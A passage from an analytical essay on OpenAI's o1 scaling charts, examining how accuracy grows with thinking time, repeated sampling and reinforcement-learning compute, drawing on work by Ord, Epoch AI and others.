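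In *Three Observations*, Altman argues for more spending despite the same uncertainty. He accepts the logarithmic relationship but asserts that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. In the formula, this means g would keep rising as models improved. He offers no data for this, and the o1 charts contain none.

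The value of an answer may also jump once it crosses a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* (2026) suggests that a single query costing $100,000 could be far better than one costing $100 if it solved an open research problem in one go, though Ord's reading is probably right for everyday use. For someone who needs one correct proof, a model that almost finds it may be worth nothing, so the price of raising an exam score from 79% to 80% is a poor guide to what that person should pay.

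### The missing numbers

The second charge, that OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, is much harder to answer than the first. The tick marks give ratios of compute but no amounts. The right-hand panel would look the same whether compute cost a tenth of a cent per problem at the first dot and ten cents at the last, or ten dollars at the first and a thousand at the last. Another tenfold increase would be trivial in the first case, but few customers would pay for it in the second.

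The logarithmic scale is also easier to miss when the axis has no numbers. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, compares two versions of a chart. One has powers of ten along the horizontal axis, which the site says are hard to overlook. In the other, a reader who misses the word "Log" in the title gets a completely wrong idea of the scale. OpenAI's readers had only the words "log scale" and the uneven spacing of the tick marks, and in the experiments, people misread those marks.

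The commercial reason for keeping absolute compute secret from competitors doesn't explain why OpenAI left out relative numbers such as 1, 10 and 100. A careful reader could already work those out from the tick marks, and OpenAI printed relative numbers when it reissued the charts in February 2025.

Secrecy doesn't explain the lack of a comparison either. For a fair chart of this kind, Forethought proposes that a developer wanting to demonstrate good scaling with thinking time should plot its model at several levels of compute, next to one line for brute force and one for people. If the developer only wants to show that a new model beats an old one, the two sets of dots must at least overlap horizontally, so that readers can compare the models at the same compute. Ord's example of a good result is a chart from the evaluation organisation METR, which plots performance on machine-learning research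 tasks against the time allowed. The human line rises much more steeply than those of the AI models.

The September charts have neither comparison line. OpenAI could have drawn the brute-force line without revealing how much compute it used, since both lines would have shared the same relative scale. It had already run o1 64 and 1,000 times per problem for other results in the same announcement. A human line would have been harder to draw, because people would have had to sit the AIME under different time limits and OpenAI would have had to decide how much compute is equivalent to an hour of a person's work.

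OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows why the overlap matters. In December 2024 its scores on ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's collection of puzzles, appeared on another chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, far above those of o1. According to Ord, most people concluded that o3 was much better. But the chart did not compare the two models at the same cost. The cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times the inference compute of the cheapest o1, and the expensive version more than a thousand times. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, which it had not done with o1. Ord thought that o3 probably was an improvement at equal cost, but he could not be sure from the public data. This chart showed the costs, so readers could see the gap, which they could not have done with the September charts.

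Ord ends his essay by suggesting that a company that provides neither comparison lines nor overlapping data may not want readers to know how well its inference compute is scaling. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suspected that AI companies know many people don't fully understand such graphs and sometimes take advantage of it, though he didn't think OpenAI was unusual in this. Neither offers direct evidence of intent. OpenAI labelled the axes as logarithmic, and five months later its chief executive told the public that returns are logarithmic, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the shape of the curve. But OpenAI didn't disclose the amounts of compute, and it left them out again when it added numbers to the axes.

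## Could outsiders reproduce the test-time curve, and does it beat repeated sampling?

OpenAI's test-time panel had no unit on its compute axis and no curve for repeated sampling. Outsiders could try to supply both, since customers could run o1-preview and o1-mini from the first day and repeated-sampling curves had come out that summer.

### Zhang's reconstruction with o1-mini

In September 2024 the AI researcher Hugh Zhang tried to reproduce the right-hand panel using o1-mini. OpenAI's API hid the chain of thought but reported how many tokens it took, so Zhang could measure compute in tokens. The API had no setting for thinking time yet, so he told the model in the prompt how many tokens to spend on each AIME problem.

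o1-mini followed these requests loosely. Between about 2⁴ (16) and 2¹¹ (2,048) tokens, asking for more produced longer reasoning, but the model used about eight times as many tokens as Zhang asked for. Its reasoning therefore ran from about 2⁷ (128) to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, a 128-fold range that is close to the hundredfold range of OpenAI's panel. Near 2¹⁴ tokens it hit a ceiling, and larger requests no longer made it think for longer.

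To spend more compute, Zhang had to switch to running o1-mini several times on each problem and taking the most common answer. Voting extended the curve to about 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens per problem, where accuracy stalled near 70%. The whole experiment cost about $50.

Zhang confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of thinking tokens on a model that anyone could pay to use, so the shape of OpenAI's curve did not depend on a private setup. He could not check the slope or height of o1's line, because the full o1 was not for sale, and he could not find out how OpenAI had varied the thinking time. The stall near 70% came after the switch to voting, so it may be a limit of voting rather than of longer thinking.

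Developers soon published similar charts. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on AIME 2024 against the number of thinking tokens allowed, and reports that accuracy improves logarithmically. Claude usually stopped before using the full allowance. OpenAI later put token counts on the axis of its chart for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The chart shows AIME 2025 accuracy at low, medium and high effort, with the axis marked from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Three points per model are too few to establish that the line is straight, but outsiders can rerun the tests.

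### Straight lines from repeated sampling

Repeated sampling, a much cruder method, gives lines of the same shape. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt got right. For the Llama and Gemma models, coverage rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several tenfold increases.

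Some of the gains were very large. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt fixed 43% at the time. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. But repetition couldn't help a model that had no chance of solving a problem, and the Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

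In these experiments the model did not get better at reasoning with more attempts, so its ten-thousandth attempt had the same chance of success as its first. Forethought uses these charts to argue that the shape of o1's line is not evidence against brute force, because coverage also looks straight between about 20% and 80%.

### Why the average is smooth

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The coverage of that problem is therefore

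coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a log-x chart this is a steep S-curve centred near 1/p attempts. With p at 1%, coverage rises from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 230 attempts. A benchmark score averages many such curves, each in a different place. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of problems that the model solves 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time:

| Attempts | Problems with p = 10% | Problems with p = 1% | Problems with p = 0.1% | Average coverage |
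|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, the average score rises a little over 30 points with each tenfold increase in attempts, about the same as Ord's reading of o1's line. The slope comes entirely from the exam's spread of difficulty. Each tenfold range of difficulty contains a third of the problems, so making ten times as many attempts solves roughly another third of the exam.

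Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. They started from a puzzle in the results of Brown and colleagues, who had found that the negative logarithm of coverage falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

For any single problem, the failure rate should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this using Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and traced the power law in the average to the hardest problems. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. When b is smaller, the benchmark contains more problems that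 are nearly impossible, and the average improves more slowly.

They also explained an exception, in which success at jailbreaking one Llama model (getting it to answer harmful requests it should refuse) rose faster than any power law. Repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no tail of very hard cases slowed the average.

When failures are rare, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the failure rate, and the odds of success are almost equal to 1 divided by that rate. The exponent b then equals the odds exponent, so the odds of a correct answer grow as compute raised to the power b.

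The same reasoning may apply to thinking time. If each AIME problem needs a certain amount of thinking time, and those times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then accuracy will rise linearly with the logarithm of the time allowed.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This is useful when something can identify the correct one, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite. On the AIME, o1 had no such help and had to commit to one answer, as a student does.

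For the AIME a perfect checker would be absurdly generous. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at each problem would "cover" about 63% of the exam without any mathematics. (Genuine attempts are better than guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached correct answers on grade-school problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.)

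Without a checker, extra attempts soon stop helping much. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per MATH problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose a single answer, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With enough attempts, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, and more attempts don't change the result. If that answer is wrong, a correct one that turns up once in a thousand attempts won't be chosen.

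A good scoring model can improve accuracy more than majority voting can. Anthropic used one to reach 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with compute equivalent to 256 samples, and reported that accuracy kept improving beyond the limits of majority voting.

Coding contests show how much scores depend on choosing which candidate programs to submit. OpenAI's o1 announcement also described a version of o1 with extra training in programming, which entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Picking 50 of the model's candidates at random would have scored 156 points on average, while OpenAI's selection method scored 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's judging system then checked the candidates.

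Even automatic checkers are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could examine had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

### OpenAI's own repeated-sampling figures

The September announcement has enough numbers to put the brute-force objection to a rough test. o1's scores of 74.4% with one attempt, 83.3% by majority vote among 64 and 93% with a scoring function choosing among 1,000 correspond to odds of 2.9, 5.0 and 13.3. If every attempt costs the same, the odds exponents are

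- majority vote: log(5.0 / 2.9) / log(64) ≈ 0.13
- scoring function: log(13.3 / 2.9) / log(1,000) ≈ 0.22

The exponent for thinking longer, from Ord's readings of the chart, is 0.60. The same calculation works for OpenAI's other models and for the experiments in *Large Language Monkeys*:

| Method | Compute multiplied by | Score | Odds exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME, thinking longer (Ord's readings) | 100 | 20% to 80% | 0.60 |
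| o1 on AIME, scoring function | 1,000 | 74.4% to 93% | 0.22 |
| o1 on AIME, majority vote | 64 | 74.4% to 83.3% | 0.13 |
| o1-preview on AIME, majority vote | 64 | 44.6% to 56.7% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o on AIME, majority vote | 64 | 9.3% to 13.4% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, perfect checker | 100 | 82.9% to 98.44% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, unit tests | 250 | 15.9% to 56% | 0.35 |
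| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, vote or reward model | 100 | 40.50% to 41.41% | 0.01 |

By this measure, longer thinking is far better than voting and clearly better than choosing with a scoring function. Its slope is comparable to the slope for repeated sampling with a perfect checker, but o1 had no checker. If o1's S-curve continued past the last dot, about 2.5 times as much thinking would have matched voting among 64 samples, and about 12.5 times as much would have matched choosing among 1,000 samples with a scoring function.

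Voting helped even less on other exams. On GPQA, voting over 64 samples raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%, but its score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

The exponent of 0.60 depends on Ord's reading of a small image. If the top dot were at 74.4%, the score OpenAI reported, the exponent would be 0.53, which is still more than twice 0.22. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to run the scoring function on 1,000 long answers. Including it would lower the 0.22 a little.

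A more serious problem is that the slopes cover different ranges of compute. OpenAI started sampling where the thinking curve ended, with o1 already at its maximal setting. The problems o1 still got wrong may be hard for both methods. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the thinking curve would have continued at 0.60 through another tenfold increase, or whether o1 could have thought for that long. Averaging the voting slope over all 64 attempts also hides where in that range the gain came. If the vote had already reached 83.3% with 16 attempts, its exponent up to there would be 0.19.

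A fairer test would start both methods from the same low-compute setting. At the left edge of the chart, o1 gets about 20% of problems right. If the sampling slopes applied there, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise that to about 31% with voting and 41% with the scoring function, compared with 80% from thinking longer. With a perfect checker and the slope measured for Llama on MATH, it would reach 76%. These sampling figures are extrapolations from slopes measured under other conditions.

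Repeated sampling can run its attempts in parallel, a practical advantage that the exponents don't reflect. A user need not wait longer for 64 attempts than for one, whereas a chain of thought 64 times as long takes at least 64 times as long to write.

### Making a model stop or continue

Open models let researchers control thinking time directly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google reasoning model. They then controlled how long it thought, using a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the thinking, they inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer at once. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model usually carried on and rechecked its work.

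Accuracy rose with thinking tokens, much as on OpenAI's panel. Adding "Wait" raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, and the curve flattened at about six additions. Majority voting among answers from the original Qwen model did not reach the same accuracy. Specifying a number of thinking tokens in the prompt, as Zhang had done with o1-mini, did not reliably control how many the model used.

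The rise from 50% to 57% is a gain of two problems out of 30. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined the two halves of the method separately and found that nearly all of the curve came from cutting the model off. Wu imposed length limits on s1 and three other models, two of which had no training on long reasoning, and all four produced a rising curve. The pattern was just as clear in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did badly on AIME at any length. Because the problems vary in difficulty, a tighter limit first stops the models from solving those that need long solutions, while they can still solve those with short ones.

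Adding "Wait" gave erratic results. The s1 model's score rose at the fourth addition and fell at the fifth, because on some problems the model alternated between a right and a wrong answer. In a repeat with more sampling, two additions raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 15.6% to 18.9% and left a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 77.8%. The distilled model kept its answer in about 98% of cases.

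Wu's distinction affects how to read the o1 chart. Interrupting almost any model at ever shorter lengths will produce a chart that slopes upwards, with the model's normal performance at the right-hand end. Such a chart shows what the model loses by thinking less. If OpenAI made its dots that way, they are little evidence of how o1 would perform with more compute than at the last dot. Wu argues that the more valuable gain comes in training, when reinforcement learning teaches o1-like models to use longer reasoning and they surpass their earlier peak. On this view, training accounts for much of any high performance at the chart's right-hand end.

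### Longer answers are often worse

Researchers can also compare the long and short answers a model produces when its answer length isn't controlled, and these comparisons tend to give the opposite result. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1, its smaller distilled versions and two other open reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO, and ranked the answers by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall, and on harder exams such as AIME they were sometimes less accurate. On questions where a model had given both right and wrong answers, the right ones were shorter on average in every model.

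Zeng and colleagues blamed failed self-revision. Long answers contained more turns marked by "Wait" or "Alternatively", so the researchers prompted the models to revise each AIME answer up to 40 more times. The models corrected a wrong answer less than 10% of the time. QwQ and the smallest distilled model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and their accuracy fell steadily. The larger distilled models improved for roughly ten revisions, and then their accuracy fluctuated.

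For the same number of tokens, independent attempts found a correct answer on more problems than revision did. Voting among 16 attempts raised the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's score from 59.8% to 72.9%, an odds exponent of 0.21. The other four models that Zeng and colleagues tested this way had exponents between 0.14 and 0.27, so the low slopes that OpenAI's voting figures imply are not unique to o1.

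These results don't show that thinking longer makes a model worse. A model finishes early when its approach is working and keeps going when it isn't, so length can be a sign of trouble. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same effect when they controlled length by rejection sampling, generating answers until one fit within a limit. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, although it had risen when they used budget forcing on the same model.

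The contrast helps clarify whether OpenAI controlled o1's thinking time or just sorted its answers by length, which the launch left unclear. In these open models, sorting by length produces a flat or falling line. OpenAI's line rises by about 60 points, which makes deliberate control more likely, though o1 could differ from these models.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied reasoning length in two ways on the same problems. In some runs they asked for a given amount of reasoning or used the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models. In others they left the amount of reasoning up to each model and ranked five answers per question by length. On logic-grid puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini was more accurate at higher effort levels, but in the runs where the length was left up to the model, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

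They also found tasks on which deliberately adding reasoning made the answers worse. One was to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with the question buried in irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning. With more, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code, and its reasoning kept returning to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 held steady on the mathematical version and improved with more reasoning on the code version. In another task, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to give less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few worked examples mostly corrected this.

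Gema and colleagues built these tasks to provoke failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. So the inverse trends don't contradict OpenAI's AIME curve, but they do show that its pattern doesn't hold for every kind of question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of problems. Models trained to use extra thinking did better on every task, but the gains varied widely and shrank as the tasks became more complex.

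Curves that rise and then fall also have a statistical explanation. According to *Does thinking more always help?*, extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied. If its usual answer is wrong, more variety at first raises the chance of getting the right one, but too much spreads the answers so widely that accuracy drops. With the same budget, running several independent chains and taking a vote gave up to 20% higher accuracy than extending one chain. This seems to conflict with the exponents from OpenAI's figures, where voting does poorly. The results probably differ because compute on o1's chart rises towards the model's full thinking time, while these experiments push models beyond the point where they would have stopped.

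### Results from 2026

Later experiments still find that more thinking stops helping after some point. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that forcing longer reasoning raises accuracy at first, but the output then becomes unstable and repetitive. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when a model's answer flips between right and wrong as its reasoning budget grows, and finds that long reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and finds both in more recent models.

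Differences in problem difficulty can still distort such comparisons. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest, even though the models in the study wrote several times as many tokens on the hard ones. Across the puzzles, more tokens went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.58), mainly because harder puzzles led to longer answers. A chart of accuracy against length that mixes easy and hard problems would therefore slope downwards even if every extra token helped.

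The broad doubt about whether o1-like models benefit from test-time compute at all has not held up well. Zeng and colleagues tested early open models, mostly small ones, and found that the weakest were the worst at revising their work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to releases from spring 2026. On advanced mathematics, expert-level questions and computer tasks, scores kept rising well past the compute budgets evaluators normally allow, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets.

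McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, one of their benchmarks, reportedly peaks. They used the rest of each budget for further calls, tools and new submissions rather than a longer chain of thought. In half of the main experiment's runs, the model was told whether each submission was correct and stopped once it succeeded. This gave it a perfect checker, which o1 lacked on the AIME. Dividing a fixed budget among independent attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as software repair, where the model builds on its earlier steps and a new attempt has to start over.

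## How much did more reinforcement learning buy, compared with longer thinking?

The two panels of OpenAI's chart share a vertical axis, and each covers a hundredfold range of compute, so readers can compare their slopes without knowing how much compute either used. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) uses this comparison to argue that reinforcement learning (RL) turns compute into accuracy far less efficiently than longer thinking does. Ord estimates that matching the effect of 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

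### The argument from the slopes

Ord reads the slope of the left chart, for reinforcement learning (RL), as "almost exactly half" that of the right chart, for thinking. On a logarithmic compute axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so the required multiple of compute is squared. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in thinking compute (100 times as much), but four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). Ten times as much RL compute gives the same gain as about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much thinking.

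Ord considers the right-hand slope typical. He finds nearly the same climb in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on a different set of AIME problems, and a similar slope for several OpenAI reasoning models on ARC-AGI. He notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or rise less steeply. The left-hand slope is harder to check because developers keep training curves confidential, so he turned to charts that OpenAI published later.

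The most useful of these, from the o3 launch video in April 2025, plots o1's and o3's accuracy on another version of the AIME against training compute. Ord reads o1's dots as covering three tenfold increases in compute and o3's as covering a fourth, while accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 in the original panel. The chart spans most of the range from 20% to 80% accuracy, so the 10,000-fold estimate no longer depends on extending a short line to twice its length.

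The presenters didn't explain what the horizontal axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it was very probably RL compute alone. The first o1 dot shows a score of around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little training in total would probably be hopeless at the AIME. If the axis included pre-training, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pre-training, which makes little sense.

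More seriously, OpenAI may have changed two things at once. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025), the company increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten. If o3's dots on the chart also had ten times as much thinking as o1's, the extra thinking could explain the whole gain over the last stretch of the chart. A straight line through Ord's two end readings is at 72.5% where the chart switches from o1 to o3. On the original test-time panel, ten times more thinking multiplied the odds of a correct answer by four, which would raise 72.5% to 91%.

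For other benchmarks, Ord had to work from token counts. OpenAI's chart comparing o1 and o3 shows o3 matching o1's accuracy with about a third as many tokens, as expected if ten times more RL compute improves accuracy as much as about three times more thinking. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third of o3's tokens to reach the same accuracy on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench. Ord writes that this is consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute for GPT-5.

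OpenAI never published how much RL compute increased between o3 and GPT-5, so comparing the two models can't test the rule. The same saving in tokens would mean that reinforcement learning scales much worse than Ord thinks if RL compute rose a hundredfold, but as well as longer thinking if it rose threefold.

Successive models also differ in more than their RL compute. Earlier in October, Ord had warned in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that comparing released models mixes in gains from every other source, which makes reinforcement learning look better than it is. Even o1 and o3 may not share a base model. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg think it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1, whereas o1 was probably built on GPT-4o.

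Ord also argues that other leading companies can't be scaling reinforcement learning notably better than OpenAI, since their models are about as good. This is weak evidence, because two companies can have equally good models at one moment even if one company's models improve much faster with more reinforcement learning. They may have started from different levels of performance or used different amounts of compute.

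### How firm is 10,000?

The figure of 10,000 comes from treating the left slope as exactly half the right. Ord's own readings, 33% and 66%, give a somewhat steeper left line, at 16.5 points per tenfold, and a smaller number:

tenfold increases needed for 60 points = 60 / 16.5 = 3.64

RL compute = 10^3.64 ≈ 4,300 times

A straight line is only an approximation to an S-curve, however, and the two panels cover different parts of the range. The odds formula allows for this. Its exponent k is 0.298 for the left panel, and going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16:

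tenfold increases needed = log₁₀(16) / 0.298 = 4.04

RL compute = 10^4.04 ≈ 11,000 times

The same two calculations can be done for the o3 chart, where accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. For each slope, the last column of the table shows how much more thinking would match ten times more RL compute.

| Chart and formula | Slope | Tenfold increases from 20% to 80% | RL compute multiplied by | Thinking equal to 10 times more RL |
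|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 panel, straight line | 16.5 points per tenfold | 3.64 | 4,300 | 3.5 times |
| o1 panel, odds | k = 0.298 | 4.04 | 11,000 | 3.1 times |
| o3 chart, straight line | 15.5 points per tenfold | 3.87 | 7,400 | 3.3 times |
| o3 chart, odds | k = 0.330 | 3.65 | 4,500 | 3.5 times |

The estimates in the last column are close together, while those for the full climb differ by a factor of 2.6. Both sets come from the same slopes, but the number of tenfold increases is an exponent, so a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in compute. Ord's rule is therefore more reliable for a single tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is worth a little over three times more thinking.

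Small errors in reading the charts affect the estimate even more than the choice of formula does. The straight-line estimate is about 1,750 if the true ends of the o1 panel are 31% and 68%, two points further out than Ord's readings, and about 13,700 if they are 35% and 64%, two points further in. With the same errors, the odds formula gives estimates from 3,700 to 44,000. The o3 chart is a better basis because it is longer. With errors of two points at both ends, its estimates range from about 2,000 to 14,000.

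The right panel is also uncertain, because its top dot may belong at 74.4%, the score OpenAI reported for o1, instead of 80%. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then raise the score by less, and matching that gain would take between 2,000 and 3,800 times more RL compute, based on the slopes in the left panel. All of these figures support Ord's main point that the factor is far larger than 100, though "thousands" would be a fairer summary than 10,000.

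Ord also extends the comparison to pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took very roughly 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them from experiments with board games, suggest that thinking has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in training. RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, so a gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. The slopes in the table give a range of 290,000 to 1.2 million. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much more speculative than the figure of 10,000, because it combines two uncertain ratios and applies them far beyond the range of any published chart.

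### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI responded to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepts that for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer, extra thinking often takes less compute than extra reinforcement learning. It mainly disagrees with Ord about how long the resulting costs will last, given how quickly prices fall. It also advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because the slopes come from a few dots on an axis without numbers and may depend on details that outsiders can't see.

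The lack of numbers is the weakest of these objections. The February 2025 version of the chart has relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold span and are enough to calculate a slope. The small number of dots is a stronger objection, as the effect of a two-point error shows.

Epoch AI's best point is that the slope for reinforcement learning can change with the training recipe. In one set of published experiments, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase becomes a 100-fold one. An improvement of that size would put reinforcement learning level with longer thinking. Epoch AI acknowledges that the experiments used far less compute than o1 did, and nobody has published a similar comparison at OpenAI's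 scale.

The training data can change the slope about as much. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with the same algorithm, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. Straight-line fits to their AIME 2024 results rise by 13 points per tenfold increase in training without the coding problems and 22 points with them. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take about 40,000 times as much training without the coding problems and 550 times as much with them. Neither line would stay straight for that long, but the gap between them shows that we can learn little about reinforcement learning in general from a single company's slope.

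Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make its early RL training efficient, because that stage was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms, and especially better and more varied training problems, have probably made the slope steeper since. This is plausible, but Epoch AI has no training curve from a newer leading model to confirm it. The o1 and o3 charts remain the best public evidence about OpenAI's own training, and they cover methods in use by April 2025.

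### Longer answers inside the training curve

Reinforcement learning changes how long a model thinks, but comparing the slopes treats training and thinking as if a developer could increase each one separately. When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it learns to check its work and try alternatives because doing so earns more reward, and its answers get longer. Ord cites a chart from the DeepSeek-R1 paper that tracks DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a separate model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, although its developers weren't trying to lengthen it.

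If o1's answers grew in the same way, the left panel includes some of the gains that the right panel measures. On the right panel, ten times more thinking adds 30 points, so three times more adds about 14. Tripling the answer length during training could therefore explain about 14 of the left panel's 33 points, and a tenfold increase could explain 30. This calculation probably overstates the effect of length, because it assumes that the earlier checkpoints could use extra length as well as the finished model does.

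OpenAI did not say whether it held answer length fixed in the left panel. If length could grow, the factor of 10,000 is too low. If it was fixed, the slope leaves out much of the benefit of training, since a better-trained model can also make use of a higher length limit.

Answers that get longer during training may even explain why the left slope is so shallow. Ord had connected the poor scaling to a shortage of information. A model in pre-training learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may learn only whether a long answer was right. He estimated that this gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same compute. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a constant disadvantage would shift the line sideways without changing its slope. The disadvantage has to grow during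 training to flatten the line, and the reader suggested longer answers as one way this could happen.

Ord agreed and worked out the size of the effect. Suppose that the length of an answer grows in proportion to n, the number of training steps so far. Each step then costs an amount proportional to n, and the total compute C grows as n². If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps,

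accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n) = a + (b / 2) × log₁₀(C)

and the slope against compute is half what it would be if every step cost the same. A hundredfold increase in compute buys only ten times as many steps. The factor of two matches the difference between OpenAI's panels, though Ord cautions that the calculation rests on some large assumptions. One of them is that thinking scales as well as pre-training, which contradicts the estimate he uses in the essay. The reader pointed out that developers could reduce the effect by controlling the length of answers during training.

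Another commenter thought that comparing slopes missed the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which more thinking stops helping. The commenter asked whether a version of xAI's Grok 4 without any reinforcement learning could match the finished model if it thought for 100 times longer, as Ord's exchange rate seems to imply. Ord agreed that training makes longer thinking productive, but replied that users then have to pay for the longer thinking every time, so reinforcement learning doesn't avoid that cost. Epoch AI similarly writes that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that no amount of thinking would have solved before, largely because models can now use longer outputs.

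The exchange rate therefore applies only where a developer can choose between more training and longer thinking. It measures how much training would replace a given amount of thinking in a model that already reasons well. A developer can't use it to work out what an untrained model could do with more time to think.

### Splitting the gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Outsiders could measure the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking separately in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. The analysis also needs the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Anthropic hasn't released a model it describes that way, so Ho and Berg assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that model. The assumption is reasonable because Anthropic calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, an upgraded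 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

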